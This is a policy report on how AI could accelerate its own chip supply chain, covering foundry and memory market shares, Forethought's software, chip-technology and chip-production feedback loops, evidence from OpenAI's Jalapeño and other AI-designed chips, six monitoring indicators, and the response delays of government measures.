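# Policy Levers over AI-Accelerated Chip Production and the Compute Supply Chain

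## How AI could speed up the making of its own chips

Companies train and run large AI systems on AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The processing capacity of these chips is usually called compute, and it depends on how many chips are in service and how fast each one is. With more compute, a developer can train a more capable system or run more copies of one it already has.

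AI systems already do some of the work of designing chips. If they take over much more of it, and later the work of building and running chip factories, better AI would lead to more and better chips, which would in turn lead to better AI. This hardware feedback loop would probably be slower than the better-known software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms and methods used to develop the next AI, because each round of the hardware loop depends on factories. But factories have owners, suppliers and physical locations, so governments can act on them in ways they cannot act on an algorithm. Several governments already do, mainly by controlling exports of chips and chipmaking machines.

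### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia designs the GPUs it sells to data centres but owns no chip factories. Its engineers decide what a chip should compute and how data should travel across it, then turn that plan into a layout of many billions of transistors. This is too many to draw by hand, so they rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software to place and wire the circuits and check whether the result will work. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, owned by the German company Siemens, dominate the EDA market. Once the design passes its checks, Nvidia sends it off for manufacture, a step called tape-out. A mistake found after tape-out can delay the chip by months.

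The design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon discs called wafers. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and Nvidia, like most designers of AI chips, uses TSMC of Taiwan. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took 75% of the world's foundry revenue, South Korea's Samsung about 6.4% and China's SMIC about 5%, according to figures from the market tracker Counterpoint Research reported in *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (Lahiri, 2026). For the second quarter, Counterpoint put TSMC's share at 73%, close to the 72.5% reported by a rival tracker, TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

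Both counts cover all chips, including the older, simpler ones used in cars and power supplies, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes that pack transistors more densely. In the third quarter, TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from the 7-nanometre generation and newer ones, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's total revenue.

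A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in the fab over several months. Machines lay down thin films, print the circuit pattern with light (lithography), and etch away what the pattern does not protect. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. It depends on the German firm Zeiss for the mirrors in them. ASML also makes DUV machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. Fabs buy most of their other tools from a handful of American and Japanese companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron.

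A processor this fast would sit idle without memory that can keep up, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Three companies supply nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures in The Tribune's *Samsung narrows SK hynix HBM lead as HBM4 shipments accelerate* (the shares sum to 101% because of rounding). These shares move quickly, and Samsung's was 21% one quarter earlier. The wider market for DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers and the type of chip stacked to make HBM, has a fourth sizable supplier, China's CXMT. It had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, behind Samsung with 38%, SK hynix with 29% and Micron with 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots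 in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one working unit. Nvidia's data-centre chips use TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), so TSMC controls a second bottleneck in the supply chain. Testing machines, most of them from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States, check the chips before and after packaging. Units that pass go to server makers, which mount them on boards and in racks for data centres.

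At that final step, electricity is often scarce, and a finished AI chip adds no usable compute without a grid connection. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a country may generate enough electricity while the district where the data centre stands lacks the substations and lines to deliver it. High-voltage lines can take longer to arrange than the power plants that feed them.

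### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, describes how AI could feed back through this chain. Forethought is a research institute in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI, and an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capabilities that AI itself drives. The paper distinguishes three feedback loops by the kind of work that AI takes over.

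In the software loop, AI does the research and engineering at AI companies. It improves training algorithms, training data and post-training, which adds skills to an already trained model. These improvements don't require new hardware. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, and improvements to existing models arrive sooner.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The number of factories stays the same, but each chip they make can do more. An improvement has to be adopted in the fab and then built into a stock of new chips, which takes many months. The delay varies widely by type of improvement. A fab can often start on a new Nvidia design immediately. An improvement to EUV machines has no effect until ASML has built the machines and a foundry has installed them, and a discovery in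 basic materials science can take far longer to affect production.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the labour, from mining the raw materials to building and running fabs. The loop increases compute by adding fabs, each of which takes years to build.

The memory market of 2026 illustrates how slowly fabs raise output, even when demand is extraordinary. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year before, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), yet shipments rose only about 4% on the previous quarter. Counterpoint attributes the revenue growth mainly to higher prices, and its research director MS Hwang expects supply to stay tight because the major new fabs start production only in 2028. TSMC also has little spare capacity. The semiconductor commentator Lu Hsing-chih, in 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率*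 (2026), expects the company's existing fabs to reach full use by the end of 2026. More output in 2027 would then have to come from new capacity, and he thinks TSMC needs to add at least 20%.

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over software research first, then chip technology research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the training data for it from their own daily work. Chip technology research, as they define it, is also mostly desk work, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that do not build AI. Its tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea takes a physical experiment. Chip production needs robots that can handle a wide range of jobs, and robotics has advanced slowly. Developers in a hurry also have an incentive to follow this order, because it puts their effort where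 results come soonest.

The loops would overlap, with software still improving when AI starts to advance chip technology. They would also start gradually, because AI will take over the tasks within each loop bit by bit, as Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* argues. A government should therefore not expect a single date on which the chip technology loop begins.

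### When a loop would accelerate

Even if AI does all the work in a loop, progress will not necessarily accelerate. That depends on how much improvement the extra work produces. Each round finishes sooner than the last if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, and takes longer if the output less than doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research on chips, that the AI workforce grows in step with the chips' computing power, and that this workforce needs 12 months to double the total amount of research ever done on chips. If that doubling makes chips twice as powerful, the workforce also doubles. The next doubling of total research requires twice as much work, but there are twice as many workers to do it, so it takes 12 months again. If each doubling of research instead multiplies chip power by 2.3, the second doubling takes 12 × 2 ÷ 2.3, or about 10.4 months, the third about 9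 and the fourth about 8. If each doubling multiplies chip power by only 1.74, the second takes nearly 14 months and the third nearly 16. Chips keep improving in that case, but more and more slowly. The example leaves out the time it takes to print the new chips, which limits how short each doubling can be.

The factor of 2.3 corresponds to 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, the central estimate for software that Forethought takes from work by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is compatible with either answer. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that diminishing returns work in the opposite direction, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

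The record looks stronger for chip technology. Forethought estimates from the industry's history that each doubling of research and development brought roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, a factor of 32. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a lower figure from the economic literature, that each doubling of investment in chips yielded about five times the computing power, or a little over two doublings. The two estimates are far apart, but both are well above the threshold.

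The argument for a feedback loop is simplest for chip production. If robots can build everything a fab needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. This puts the loop at the threshold for accelerating growth, and any improvement in the robots pushes it past that threshold.

Forethought uses these considerations to give rough odds that progress would accelerate. It also estimates how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. It measures this in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

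| Loop | Odds of acceleration, alone | Odds together with the loops above it | Room for growth, alone | Room together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | – | about 12 orders of magnitude | – |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% | about 6 | about 18 |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% | about 5 | about 23 |

The software estimate is the least certain, at about 13 orders of magnitude in the summary of the paper's PDF edition. The paper guesses that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 10^29 calculations to train. A human brain needs perhaps 10^24 to learn what it knows, so matching the brain's efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude, and the paper allows about seven more for learning better than a brain does. It estimates that chip technology could improve by two orders of magnitude with current chipmaking methods,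 and by six if engineers approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use. The estimate of five orders of magnitude for chip production assumes energy captured on Earth, and capturing all of the sun's output would add nine more.

The paper describes these numbers as very rough. The odds assume that AI has already taken over all the work in the loop and that no regulation, conflict or other human obstacle gets in the way. The 65% and the 80% therefore apply only if governments do not intervene in the loops.

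Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the first, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate by themselves, and progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up as fabs multiply. In the second, software improves by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls, and hardware slowly takes over. In the third, which is the hardest for policy, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds faster ways to bring new chips into production and build fabs. The delays in the hardware loops would then have shrunk before those loops got going, so lags measured today are a poor guide to this scenario.

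80,000 Hours considers the evidence for a hardware loop stronger than the evidence for a software one, partly because a version of the hardware loop already operates through revenue. The leading AI companies have expanded their compute about three- to fourfold a year while their revenues grew four- to fivefold a year, and revenue pays for more chips. This cycle does not require AI to design chips, so a government that monitored only the use of AI in chip design would miss it.

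### Who would hold power over each loop

Forethought argues that in a software loop, power would lie with whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Most AI compute is in the United States, and most leading developers are American, so a software explosion would most likely happen there. If it went far enough, a single company could leave all the others behind.

Once better chips become necessary, the owners of chips and algorithms still have direct control, but companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands can delay them. If the loop also depends on building fabs, it needs the mining, construction and energy industries too. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to matter more in that case, because they combine an industrial base with rules that let them build quickly.

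The hardware loop therefore gives governments more points at which to act than the software loop does. A company can turn a software idea into a working model inside its own data centre, with no outside supplier and no shipment for customs to stop, so the computers are about the only physical thing a government can control. Each turn of the hardware loop needs licences for design software, a tape-out, time on a foundry's machines, spare parts for those machines, memory, packaging and a grid connection. Several of these steps have only one to three serious suppliers. A government can withhold machines from a buyer, or require a foundry to report what it makes and for whom. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also applies its export controls to foreign-made goods if producers used US technology to make them. A group of governments could go further and agree on a production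 cap, a legal limit on how much AI chip capacity anyone may make in a given period.

A supply chain with more points of control is not necessarily easier to control. Every measure has a response delay, which is the time from seeing a reason to act until the measure changes the amount of usable compute. If that delay is longer than the loop, the measure comes too late. An agreement also carries the risk of breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks it and quickly uses the capacity it built up while the agreement held. Finally, only some governments hold the points of control. Marciniak describes this hold as structural power that does not come directly from military superiority. Governments without it have a strong reason to build alternatives. China's share of the foundry and memory markets is small, but SMIC's revenue reached another record in the third quarter of 2026, as Lahiri notes.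 As the loop comes to depend more on new fabs, any limit would need more governments to take part for it to hold.

### Grounds for doubt

Better chips require physical experiments as well as better thinking. A new transistor or etching recipe has to go onto test wafers in a real fab, and the researchers have to wait for the result. The historical returns to chip research come from decades in which the industry expanded its laboratories and equipment along with its staff, so the return will be lower if AI multiplies the researchers while the test lines stay as they are. Forethought concedes this but still thinks each doubling of thought will probably yield more than one doubling of output. If thinking accounts for a fifth of the five doublings in Forethought's reading of history, then doubling the thinking alone yields one doubling, exactly the threshold. On the lower figure from 80,000 Hours,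 thinking would have to account for roughly two fifths. If some experiments have no substitute at all, then beyond a certain point extra researchers only wait longer for the test line. The need for physical experiments is probably the best reason to put the odds for the chip technology loop below Forethought's 65%.

Scarce inputs are a more serious constraint on chip production. Electricity looks like a harder problem than raw materials, where Forethought fairly replies that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity. If that use doubled every year, it would exceed all present generation after seven doublings, though more efficient chips would delay this. Local grids run out of capacity much sooner. In West London, where data centres have helped use up the spare capacity, some housing developers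 were told from 2022 onwards that they might wait until 2037 for a connection, according to a London Assembly report cited by Marciniak. The loop could still accelerate eventually, but such constraints make it likely that the early rounds would be slow and that spending would first raise prices, as it has with memory.

Forethought's 80% for chip production applies once machines can do all the physical work, but it is not an estimate of whether or when that will happen. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if they were converted. Making robots skilled enough to install and maintain a fab's equipment is harder than making them in large numbers, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that robots may remain unable to do enough tasks, or that the law may not allow them to.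 Without capable robots, demand for chips could also run out, because the remaining work would be physical and an additional AI chip would eventually earn less than it costs to make.

Economists are mostly sceptical that any of this would speed up growth, and asset prices do not seem to reflect an expectation that it will. 80,000 Hours responds that most economic models treat AI as a tool that assists workers and never replaces them, so the disagreement is largely about what AI will be able to do. Even those who expect hardware and robots to drive the change, with little help from software, expect it to gather speed over five to 20 years.

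## Judging how far the loop has closed

The hardware loop closes when AI makes a chip better or earlier than people alone would have, and that chip is then used to help produce the next AI. Companies publicise the first step far more than the second. As of late 2026, the evidence is strongest for design, where AI has improved parts of at least one working AI chip. There is much less evidence that AI has raised the output of chip factories. The chip with the best-documented help from AI will add little compute before 2027.

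### What AI did on Jalapeño

That chip is Jalapeño, the first OpenAI has designed for itself, in partnership with the American chip company Broadcom. It handles inference, which means running finished models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI did not design it for training. It could still contribute to the loop, because AI systems that do research also run on inference chips.

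In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI writes that AI enabled its team to go from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Engineers used AI to explore ways of implementing the design, shorten the rounds of measuring and checking, and improve the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI does not claim that AI invented the chip's architecture.

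*Silicon is starting to design silicon*, in Tom's Hardware, reports the figures OpenAI's engineers gave for the circuits in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual industry conference. AI improved on human designs by 56% for a multiplier of BF16 numbers (a 16-bit format common in AI), 21% for a block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers, and 10% for a 32-bit accumulator, which keeps running totals. The matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in a language model, were 10% smaller, and the units that apply one operation to many numbers at once were 8% smaller.

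It is hard to tell from these gains how much better the whole chip is. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the 56% as a gain in power, performance and area, but does not give separate figures for each. The area figures are clearer but apply to only part of the chip. If the matrix units filled 40% of the chip, for example, making them 10% smaller would free 4% of its area.

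The nine-month figure depends on the starting point. According to ServeTheHome's notes from the conference, the nine months run from the first RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic, and the architecture concept dates from late 2024. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, also gives roughly 16 months.

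The normal time for such a project is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware puts it at one and a half to two years for a custom chip designed from scratch, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out. By these estimates, a 16-month project saves between two and 20 months. Comparing only the nine months of detailed design with the full three years from concept to tape-out would greatly exaggerate the saving.

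AI was also only one reason for the speed. When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, it credited its models, Broadcom's expertise, and close work between its own hardware and software teams. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. The closest thing to a public estimate of AI's contribution comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that the models found about twenty improvements that would have taken people another month, and that the company's experts already expected many of the others. Saving a month is useful on a 16-month project, but it explains only a small part of the gap between Jalapeño's development time and an ordinary chip's.

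The outside checks cover the chip's performance but not AI's share of the work. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that models on Jalapeño scored about as well on a mathematics test as they do on Nvidia chips. However, OpenAI supplied all the performance numbers, and it reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the fairer comparison, but still place Jalapeño ahead on output per watt and about level on cost.

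AI has continued to improve Jalapeño's performance since tape-out. OpenAI says that AI-written code for selected parts of one model runs 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than its human experts' code. The team also used OpenAI's Codex coding agent to get three models that were not in the original plan running at high performance within two months. Better code gets more work out of an existing chip without any new manufacturing, so a government that recorded only tape-outs and shipments would miss this part of the loop.

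### Layouts, simulations and prototypes

Most other claims about AI-designed chips concern designs at an earlier stage. Simulation shows that a design's logic works on the chosen tests. Running the design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, shows that the logic works in real hardware, though much more slowly than on a purpose-built chip. Only manufacturing the design shows whether it meets its targets for speed, power use and cost.

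Google's AlphaChip has gone furthest into production but does the narrowest job. It places a chip's large blocks using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error against a score. People decide what those blocks are and what the chip does. According to Tom's Hardware, Google DeepMind said in 2024 that the previous three generations of TPUs had used AlphaChip layouts.

Researchers have argued for years over how good those layouts are. Google's team described the method in *Nature* in 2021 and claimed that it matched or beat human engineers. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that older optimisation techniques and commercial software generally did as well or better. AlphaChip's lead developers replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, in which the system first practises on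 other chips, and had used far less computing power. Google's continued use of AlphaChip shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not how much worse the TPUs would have been with another method, which is what matters for the loop.

The start-up Verkor has automated much more of the process, but for simpler chips. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that the company's AI agent turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. They estimate that the processor is about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. People wrote the requirements and supplied the tools, and the agent did the rest. It checked its work against a standard simulator, and Verkor does not report having fabricated the chip. The agent sometimes reasoned about hardware code as if it ran line by line like ordinary software. When the requirements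 lacked a measurable performance target, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects remain essential.

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a much larger job. Using newer models, the agent worked for 80 hours from a research paper and about a page of instructions. It designed an inference accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units and fitted it to an FPGA. The tests were modest, partly because the team had few simulation servers. The full-model test ran all 36 layers of a small language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens, or a few dozen words. Verkor wrote both reports itself, though it has promised to release the first processor's code, which would let others check that design.

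Redwood, from the start-up Architect Labs, also exists only on an FPGA. Buntz (2026) reports in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that two human architects wrote the specification and the company's AI generated the design from it in under two weeks. The company says a version made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small module for robots and drones, while using about 47% less power. To make this comparison, the company set a projection from an FPGA running at 250 MHz against measurements of a real Nvidia product. Redwood has never been through tape-out, so Peddie calls the project a prototype and a projection in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

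Ricursive Intelligence aims most directly to close the loop. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded the company in 2025 to automate chip design from start to finish, so that AI and the chips it runs on improve each other. For now, an official should treat this as a statement of intent. Evidence would require a manufactured chip, a record of what the engineers did, and a measurement by someone outside the company.

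The academic record supports this caution. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) reviews earlier research on chip design with language models and finds no resulting chip in regular service with a record of its performance over time. One of the projects that came closest was a microcontroller on an old 130-nanometre process. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of the field, finds few tests on AI accelerators. It includes one further case at Google, where the AlphaEvolve system simplified an arithmetic circuit for a TPU. Companies probably know more than they publish. Nvidia, for example, trains specialised models on its own designs and documents, and outsiders cannot measure what it gains from them.

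### AI inside the fab

Fabs used machine learning long before today's language models, so its presence in a factory does not show that the chip production loop has started. A better test is whether AI now lets the same machines and workers produce more good chips.

Mask computation is the clearest example of a step that has become much faster. A mask carries the pattern that a lithography machine prints on the wafer. Light blurs the pattern at such small scales, so engineers distort it in advance to make it print correctly, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. Nvidia sells software, cuLitho, that moves this calculation from ordinary processors to GPUs, and TSMC began using it in production in 2024. Nvidia reported that the move made the calculation roughly 45 to 60 times faster and that generative AI then doubled the speed again, so by its own figures most of the gain came from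 faster processors rather than AI. Faster calculation gets a new mask to the fab sooner, but it does not make the lithography machine print more wafers per hour.

In defect detection, software sorts microscope images of wafers and helps engineers trace a fault to the machine that caused it. In process control, it uses sensor readings to predict when a machine is drifting and to correct the settings before wafers go bad. Both can raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and so produce more working chips without a new factory. But a fab where 80% of chips already work can increase output by at most a quarter this way, and a mature production line has less room to improve than a new one.

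Robots already carry wafers around modern fabs, on overhead rails and between machines. People still do most of the installation and repair, the work that matters most for building new fabs quickly.

Independent figures for any of these effects are scarce. Foundries guard their yield figures closely, and the equipment and software companies that publish improvements choose which production lines to report. Memory sales in 2026 offer a rough check. Memory makers had strong reasons to get more output from their existing fabs, yet their extra revenue came mainly from higher prices. AI may have contributed to the small rise in shipments, but nothing suggests that production is no longer limited by fab capacity.

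### A faster step and a faster whole

AI has so far touched only a small part of Jalapeño's schedule. The team began in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI plans to start deployment by the end of 2026, Axios reports that the number of systems this year will be limited, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027. The time from first hires to volume supply is therefore about 41 months, with 16 before tape-out and about 25 after it.

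Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI had designed Jalapeño instantly, the other 25 months would have remained, and the whole project would have gone about 1.6 times as fast. Verkor forecasts that teams using its system will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months. Even then, a chip otherwise on Jalapeño's schedule would take 28 to 31 months, 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as the real one. The month that Brockman mentions shortens the whole schedule by 2% to 3%.

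Much of the time after tape-out goes to physical work that AI design tools do not speed up. Engineers cannot test the first chips until they come back from the fab, and testing often leads to a revised version. Jalapeño's revision was already in the fab in August 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt than the first version. The chip then needs volume production, memory, packaging and data centres. Shan and colleagues think the remaining hurdles are mostly in producing and running the hardware.

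Chip design also has slow steps. Krishna and colleagues found that human review became the main bottleneck once their agent could do large tasks alone. By common estimates, checking already accounts for more than half of a chip design's cost. Companies have good reason not to skip it, because a new set of masks for a leading process costs over $30 million.

Faster design can still matter more than the total suggests, because companies work on several generations at once. OpenAI has a second chip deep in development and a third taking shape while the first is still on its way to data centres. If design time halves, new generations could arrive more often, even though each one takes years to reach users. Officials should therefore record the interval between generations, which will probably shorten first, as well as the time from first design to volume supply.

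### Six indicators

Six measurements would cover most of the loop. Private companies hold most of the data, and every measurement can mislead.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | What gives a false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Design-to-tape-out time | Chip designers; the foundry knows the tape-out date | A late start to the clock, reused blocks, or a simpler chip |
| Yield ramp: time for a new chip or process to reach a set share of working chips | Foundries and their largest customers | Smaller chips, or designs that remain saleable with some cores switched off |
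| Fab construction time: from breaking ground to the first saleable wafers | Fab owners, permit offices and grid operators | Faster permits, or an empty building that stood ready before the order for machines |
| Equipment lead time: from order to delivery | ASML and other toolmakers, and the fabs that buy from them | A slump in orders, which shortens the wait without any gain in productivity |
| Share of work done without people | Design companies, EDA vendors and fabs, in their logs | A count of easy tasks, or one that leaves out human review |
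| Compute spent on chip research | AI companies, chip designers and cloud providers | Wasteful agents, or ordinary simulation counted as AI |

Design-to-tape-out time is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also easy to misread, as Jalapeño shows. It should be measured from a fixed event, such as the day the first budget is approved or the first engineer joins the project. A fixed start matters even more if the measure might one day trigger a legal duty, because companies would then have a reason to choose a convenient date. Comparing a company's chips with its own earlier ones also helps, since two successive Nvidia generations have more in common than an Nvidia chip and a start-up's first attempt do.

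Yield has to be measured by counting only fully working chips. Jalapeño has spare capacity in its cores and memory channels, so OpenAI can use chips with minor faults. This is sensible engineering, but including those chips in the count can make a ramp look faster when nothing in the fab has changed.

Officials can judge whether the chip production loop has begun by tracking plant construction times and equipment lead times, both of which should fall if AI and robots take over the work. Construction times take years to measure, and an announced project such as Terafab, the giant chip plant planned by Elon Musk's companies, should not count until it produces saleable wafers. Equipment lead times are available sooner but are harder to interpret, because a demand boom could lengthen them even while AI makes toolmakers more productive. The number of machines each toolmaker ships, and how many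 workers it employs, would show which effect is stronger.

The share of work done without people is the most direct indicator of how far the loop has closed, but it has no agreed definition. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) provides a usable record for one small project. A human set the goals, proposed the main directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while AI agents wrote and tested the code. The paper also lists what the worker agents ran, including 115 simulations and 40 FPGA builds. Companies could keep the same kind of record for commercial chips. Hours of human work per finished design would be a better overall measure than the share of code that AI wrote, because AI can write nearly all the code while people still spend months checking it.

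Compute used for chip research would be the earliest warning sign, since companies pay for AI labour before its designs reach a fab. However, more compute does not always mean more progress. Verkor's agent used 12 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process, here weighted by price) on its inference accelerator as on its first processor. It also sometimes spent 20 minutes rechecking a design to answer a question whose answer it already had. An official should compare the compute used with the results, such as finished designs and chip quality.

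A demand boom is the most likely cause of a false alarm across all six. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, alongside heavy investment in chips. Most of that growth could happen without AI helping to design or make chips. Dividing output by inputs helps distinguish a boom from a rise in productivity. A foundry that ships 30% more wafers with 30% more machines has expanded, but if it ships 30% more with the same machines and staff, it has become more productive, and AI becomes a plausible cause. Prices also help, since a boom tends to raise them, while higher productivity tends to lower the cost of a given amount of compute.

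In late 2026, an outsider can partly measure the first indicator and find scattered examples of the last two. For yield, construction and equipment, public data do not separate the effect of AI from other factors.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The indicators can show that AI is speeding up chip work without showing whether the loop would keep accelerating on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for this and applies it to the software loop. The test is whether AI alone could make progress accelerate if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

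Their test multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds one:

return to research × research effort gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They set the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many AI benchmarks. On that index, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For each doubling to take no longer than the last, the second number has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability has to raise research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency roughly double research effort, which is just enough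 for the next doubling to take the same time.

The observed figure is lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when measured gains in engineers' productivity were close to zero. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point over the 16 points, so a 4.5-point gain raises research effort by about half. By this calculation, the feedback exists, but each round is slower than the last unless companies add people or compute.

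The result is fragile and could be wrong in either direction. Self-reported gains tend to be too high, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. They also cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. But the threshold could also be too high. One estimate in their paper puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, and that change alone would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They and their colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an official would learn more from repeating the calculation every few months than from the 9% itself.

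None of this measures the hardware loop yet, because the calibration holds compute fixed and Cunningham and colleagues leave hardware research to future work. Their formula can be roughly extended to hardware, since it treats a doubling of compute like a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Using Forethought's figure for the historical return, five doublings of computing power per doubling of research, AI would have to raise chip research effort by only about 3% per point of capability. Using the lower return from 80,000 Hours, the threshold is about 7%.

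Those thresholds apply to the whole research effort, including physical experiments, so they are harder to reach than they look. If AI speeds up only the thinking, and that is a fifth of the effort, the 3% becomes 15% again. The formula also leaves out the time needed to manufacture chips and replace old ones, so the effects of a loop that passed the test could still take years to appear. OpenAI's circuit gains cannot supply the missing number, because they measure the quality of particular blocks, not how much more research a chip team gets done.

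A government could get a first estimate fairly cheaply by surveying managers at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Managers at the chip companies could be asked the same about twice the engineers with the same test lines, and twice the test lines with the same engineers. If they expected little from extra engineers alone, physical experiments would be the main limit on the chip technology loop, and more AI labour would do little to speed it up.

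## Estimating how long each measure takes to act

Compute keeps growing while officials confirm a warning sign, argue about what to do and pass a law. A limit that would have been strict enough at the first sign may be far too loose once it takes effect. To compare measures, an official therefore has to estimate the response delay of each one, L, which has four parts:

- detection, the time needed to confirm that the first sign is real
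- decision, the time a government or group of governments takes to choose a measure
- legal entry into force, including any notice period or court challenge
- the pipeline of goods already ordered or half made, which still become usable compute after the law applies

If the world's compute doubles every D months, it grows by this factor before the measure acts:

growth = 2^(L/D)

Suppose L is 30 months. If compute doubles every 12 months, it grows to 5.7 times its starting level before the measure acts (two and a half doublings). If it doubles every six months, it grows to 32 times that level (five doublings).

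Total compute growth over the delay is the product of the growth in each stage. Suppose the 30 months consist of three for detection, six for decision, nine for the law to take effect and 12 for the pipeline. If compute doubles every 12 months, it grows by factors of about 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2 in these stages, or about 5.7 overall, as before. A government that had already passed a law to apply once a set condition was met would save the nine legal months, and compute would grow 3.4-fold instead. If compute doubles every six months, the same preparation would cut the growth from 32-fold to 11-fold.

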